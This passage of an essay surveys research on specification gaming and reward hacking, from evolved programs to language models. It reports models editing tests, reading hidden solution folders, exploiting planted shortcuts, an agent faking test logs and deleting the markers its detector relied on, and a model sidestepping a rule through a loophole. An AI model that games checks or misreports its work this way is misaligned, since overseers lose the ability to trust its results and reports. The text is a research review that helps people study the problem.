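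Technical writers often cite Krakovna's list instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a "widely used catalog" and cites it for the claim that specification gaming has occurred in dozens of real cases across robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, cites both the DeepMind post and the spreadsheet. Readers who follow these citations get the evolution stories second-hand, usually in a sentence or two. *Winning at All Cost* (2025), on specification gaming in language models, cites the collection directly, along with the 2001 paper that resulted from Ofria's experiment.

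The fullest use of the stories is a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among its six authors. Sixteen anecdotes are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public descriptions. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to fake success. The authors mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, because they wanted behaviour that had surprised researchers working on something else. Like the original collection, the sequel includes successes, such as the unconventional move that helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their 2016 match.

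Dharna and colleagues take the 2018 stories to show that evolution routinely surprises the people who run it. They argue that complex learning systems in general do the same, and that today's large models can make the old failures worse. Their examples show that such surprises also happen outside evolution. They also call unexpected behaviour "commonplace" in modern AI, but 26 selected stories can't establish that by themselves.

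## What measured studies add to the anecdotes

### No count of the ordinary runs

The collection proves that evolution can exploit a poorly designed score, but it can't show how often this happens. Estimating the rate would also require counting the runs in which nothing odd occurred, but the organizers asked only for surprises and published the best ones. The 90 submissions could have come from 900 experiments or 90,000, so the rate of surprises could be one in ten or one in a thousand.

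The anecdotes could overstate or understate how common surprises are. Asking for good stories makes surprises look more frequent than they are, but researchers also forget them, or fix the problem and never mention it. Because some cases go unreported, Lehman thought the field might underrate how common reward hacking is, and he wrote that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms has run into it. Even if he is right, a career can include thousands of runs, so reward hacking could still be rare in any single run.

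Lehman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", because the stories are so numerous and varied. They proposed checking this by surveying practitioners about how often their experiments surprise them. No such survey seems to have been published, and the 2026 sequel again consists of selected stories. A survey would in any case measure surprise rather than exploits, and practitioners who have seen an exploit many times won't be surprised when it happens again.

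### A count of GenProg's repairs

Researchers have systematically counted the results of one system in the collection, GenProg, the program-repair tool that produced the empty list and deleted the test files. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large, widely used programs. Because they released the patches and the testing software, Qi, Long and colleagues were able to check every patch in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015).

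| | Patches | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 414 | 55 |
| Gave the right output on the test inputs | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the patches failed the tests they were supposed to have passed, because the testing software was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error, not that the image was correct. For PHP, GenProg ran the test script on the version of PHP it was trying to repair, so a bad enough patch could pass by crashing the script. In his 2013 talk, Weimer had mentioned crashes that counted as passes, but the recount showed how much they mattered, since only 29 of the 196 PHP patches really passed.

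Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting or skipping one piece of code. Typically, the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, and GenProg removed the feature. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a safety check from libtiff and reopened a security hole.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, slightly more than GenProg in both cases. Deleting code is sometimes the right repair, and Kali correctly fixed both of the bugs that GenProg had. On these bugs, GenProg's evolutionary search did no better than a simple program that tries one deletion after another.

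The researchers corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added two more tests it produced none. In Weimer's web server story, by contrast, one extra test had led to a good repair. GenProg may have been unable to reach the correct patches. A later tool could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make. GenProg's score also gave it little guidance, since most of the programs initially failed only one test, and a partial repair scored no better than no repair.

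Long and Rinard, two of the four researchers, had developed competing repair tools, so they had some interest in the result. But the team published a test exposing each wrong patch, so anyone can check their verdicts. A bigger limit is that the figures describe one tool, working with tests that people had written for human programmers, so they can't be applied to walking robots or Avida.

### When a score can be hacked

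Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached the problem mathematically. They compare two reward functions, the true one and the proxy used in its place. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

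The proxy (1) ranks π′ above π, while the true reward (2) ranks π above π′. Sims's first score was hackable in this sense because it ranked a tall creature that fell over above a slow one that walked.

A proxy can leave something out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner cares equally about having the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned. If the score counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never score more for a result the owner likes less, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

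That safety disappears once the robot can choose at random, with any probabilities. Suppose it has three actions, A, B and C, which are worth 3, 1 and 0 to the owner and score 3, 2 and 0. The actions are in the same order by worth and by score. But a coin flip between A and C is worth 1.5 on average and also scores 1.5, while B is worth 1 and scores 2, so the owner prefers the coin flip even though B scores higher.

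The main theorem generalizes this. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores them all equally. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. But if the set of policies is finite, a useful proxy that can't be hacked always exists. This case covers many of the evolved programs in the collection, because they contain no randomness and have a limited length, though such a proxy may still be hard to find.

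A proxy reward can be "hackable" without ever being hacked. The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exist somewhere, and a search may never find it. Skalse and colleagues say that only experiments can settle how often a search does. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### Rates in language models

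Language models have made it much easier to count how often a system hacks its tests, because a researcher can give a model the same task hundreds of times. In June 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had done so in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks and in less than 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could usually see the code that scored it. Some models altered the clock that timed their programs.

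METR also varied the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints a table of the results. In it, o3 hacked 80% of the time both with the original prompt and when METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate rose to 95% when METR asked o3 to use only methods the designer had probably intended, and none of the wordings brought it below 70%.

It is often hard to tell whether a run contains a hack. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They changed a test in existing programming tasks so that it contradicted the written description, for example by requiring an answer of 5 where the description implied 4. They told the models to follow the description, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on bugs in real software, but only 2.9% of those based on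 short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with, a hack similar to that of the GenProg candidate that left the test nothing to compare.

These figures measure what a model does when the honest result is failure, so they provide little evidence about everyday work. They also varied widely with the set-up. On one version of the puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one with instructions to stop and report faulty tests. On the harder software tasks, giving it a formal way to give up and ask for a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

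In two newer tests, from August 2026, an agent can usually succeed without cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the solution and the hidden tests for each of 89 computing tasks in a folder named "admin" and used software to record whether an agent opened them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model opened them.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
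|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column is the hardest to interpret. A note in the folder explained what the files were but didn't forbid anyone to open them. In one run Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so and offered to redo the work without them, but the run still counted as a hack. The software also couldn't detect exploits that didn't involve the folder. The middle column is closer to ordinary practice, since a designer who asks for honest work can't name a loophole nobody has noticed.

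*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) places shortcuts in the data. In one task, an agent had to predict a number for each record, and records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could score well on the public test by looking up the same source's values in the training data instead of learning the real pattern, but this method fails on new sources. Across three tasks and seven agents, language-model judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. An explicit warning against shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Some of the runs without the warning arguably show a modelling mistake rather than cheating, because the instructions asked for a high public score and a lookup is a sensible method if the same sources will appear again.

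Researchers planted the shortcuts in all of these benchmarks except METR's. Rogero also reports a count by Cursor, a coding-tool company, on a standard benchmark with no planted shortcut. Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Claude had found a known fix instead of working one out.

The rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, and much of that variation comes from the tests. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two older benchmarks, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four in the "admin" test and least often on ImpossibleBench. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling such results into one rate. A single rate of cheating would mean little for AI systems, as it would for evolution.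 But each of these studies has a denominator, so researchers can compare rates across conditions, which they can't do with the anecdotes.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning. The tests used eight settings, five of which had nothing to do with programming. In one, a customer service agent could protect its rating by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. In every pair, the model gamed the task more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in the programming settings, perhaps because much of the training consisted of programming tasks. It is less clear whether more capable models hack more, and Rogero lists studies with findings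 on both sides.

### Evolution with a language model making the changes

Some recent systems combine the two methods. They keep a population of programs and select by score, as in the collection, but the changes come from a language model instead of random mutation.

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, and a program tests each new version on programming tasks. Its success rate on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Some versions falsely reported running tests and produced fake logs of the results. The researchers tried to evolve away this behavior by scoring agents on it, using markers in the logs to detect whether a tool had really run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to, which hid the false claims from the detector without eliminating them.

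Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner met the same problem in 2025, when they applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. Their checking program allowed for tiny rounding errors, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, so the differences between the distances were too small to register. William Punch's carbon atoms had also ended up in one place. The mathematicians then used exact arithmetic where they could and gave credit only for what the checker could prove. They found that designing a checker without loopholes took considerable human effort.

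These are also anecdotes, with no count of the successful runs, but they show that the old failures don't depend on random mutation. The selected answer was still a heap of points even with a language model, which can define a polygon.

### Blind selection and trained models

A sceptic could still object that evolution is a poor guide to modern AI, because the crude failures in the collection came from systems that, like Sims's creatures, could not represent what their designers wanted. A language model, by contrast, has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its user can state the purpose of a task in plain words. Lehman himself left the comparison open in 2019, partly because some evolutionary algorithms have no fixed objective.

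Models often hack even when they can tell what the user wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. Prasad and colleagues used two judges to identify hacking, and in the runs that both classed as hacking, six of the seven agents nearly always named the shortcut or questioned their own method. Training by score has the same basic weakness as selection by score, since it reinforces whatever scored well. The results of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues fit this explanation but don't prove it, because models also became more able to carry out some of the exploits.

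But the objection is right about remedies. The stories are a better guide to how a bad score goes wrong than to what will fix it in a system that understands language. No instruction could have stopped a simulated creature from falling over, but a one-sentence instruction brought three of the five models in the "admin" test down to zero. Such instructions can also have loopholes. After being told not to read the folder, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts inside it on the grounds that the rule covered only reading.

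### The complaint against anecdotes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking episodes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. Washoe might have invented a name for the swan, or might only have signed for the water and then for the bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming similarly relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and too readily describes behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

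Most of the collection avoids this problem because its claims are more modest. Reporting that a creature scored well by falling over involves no claim about its mind, and anyone with the program can check it. Many of the stories also include a rough control. Feldt traced the perfect braking scores to a fault in the simulator. When Ellefsen's team presented food and poison in random order, the networks that had relied on alternation lost their advantage. Ape researchers had no comparable way to inspect Washoe's internal workings and see which explanation was right.

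The complaint does apply to the claim that surprise is common, because supporting that claim requires a count and nobody made one. It applies most strongly to Clune's spoken version of the Avida story, in which the organisms "play stupid". It also applies to some of the newer measurements. The judges used by Prasad and colleagues could count sentences in which an agent mentioned a shortcut, but concluding that the agent intended to cheat takes the kind of inference that got the ape researchers into trouble.
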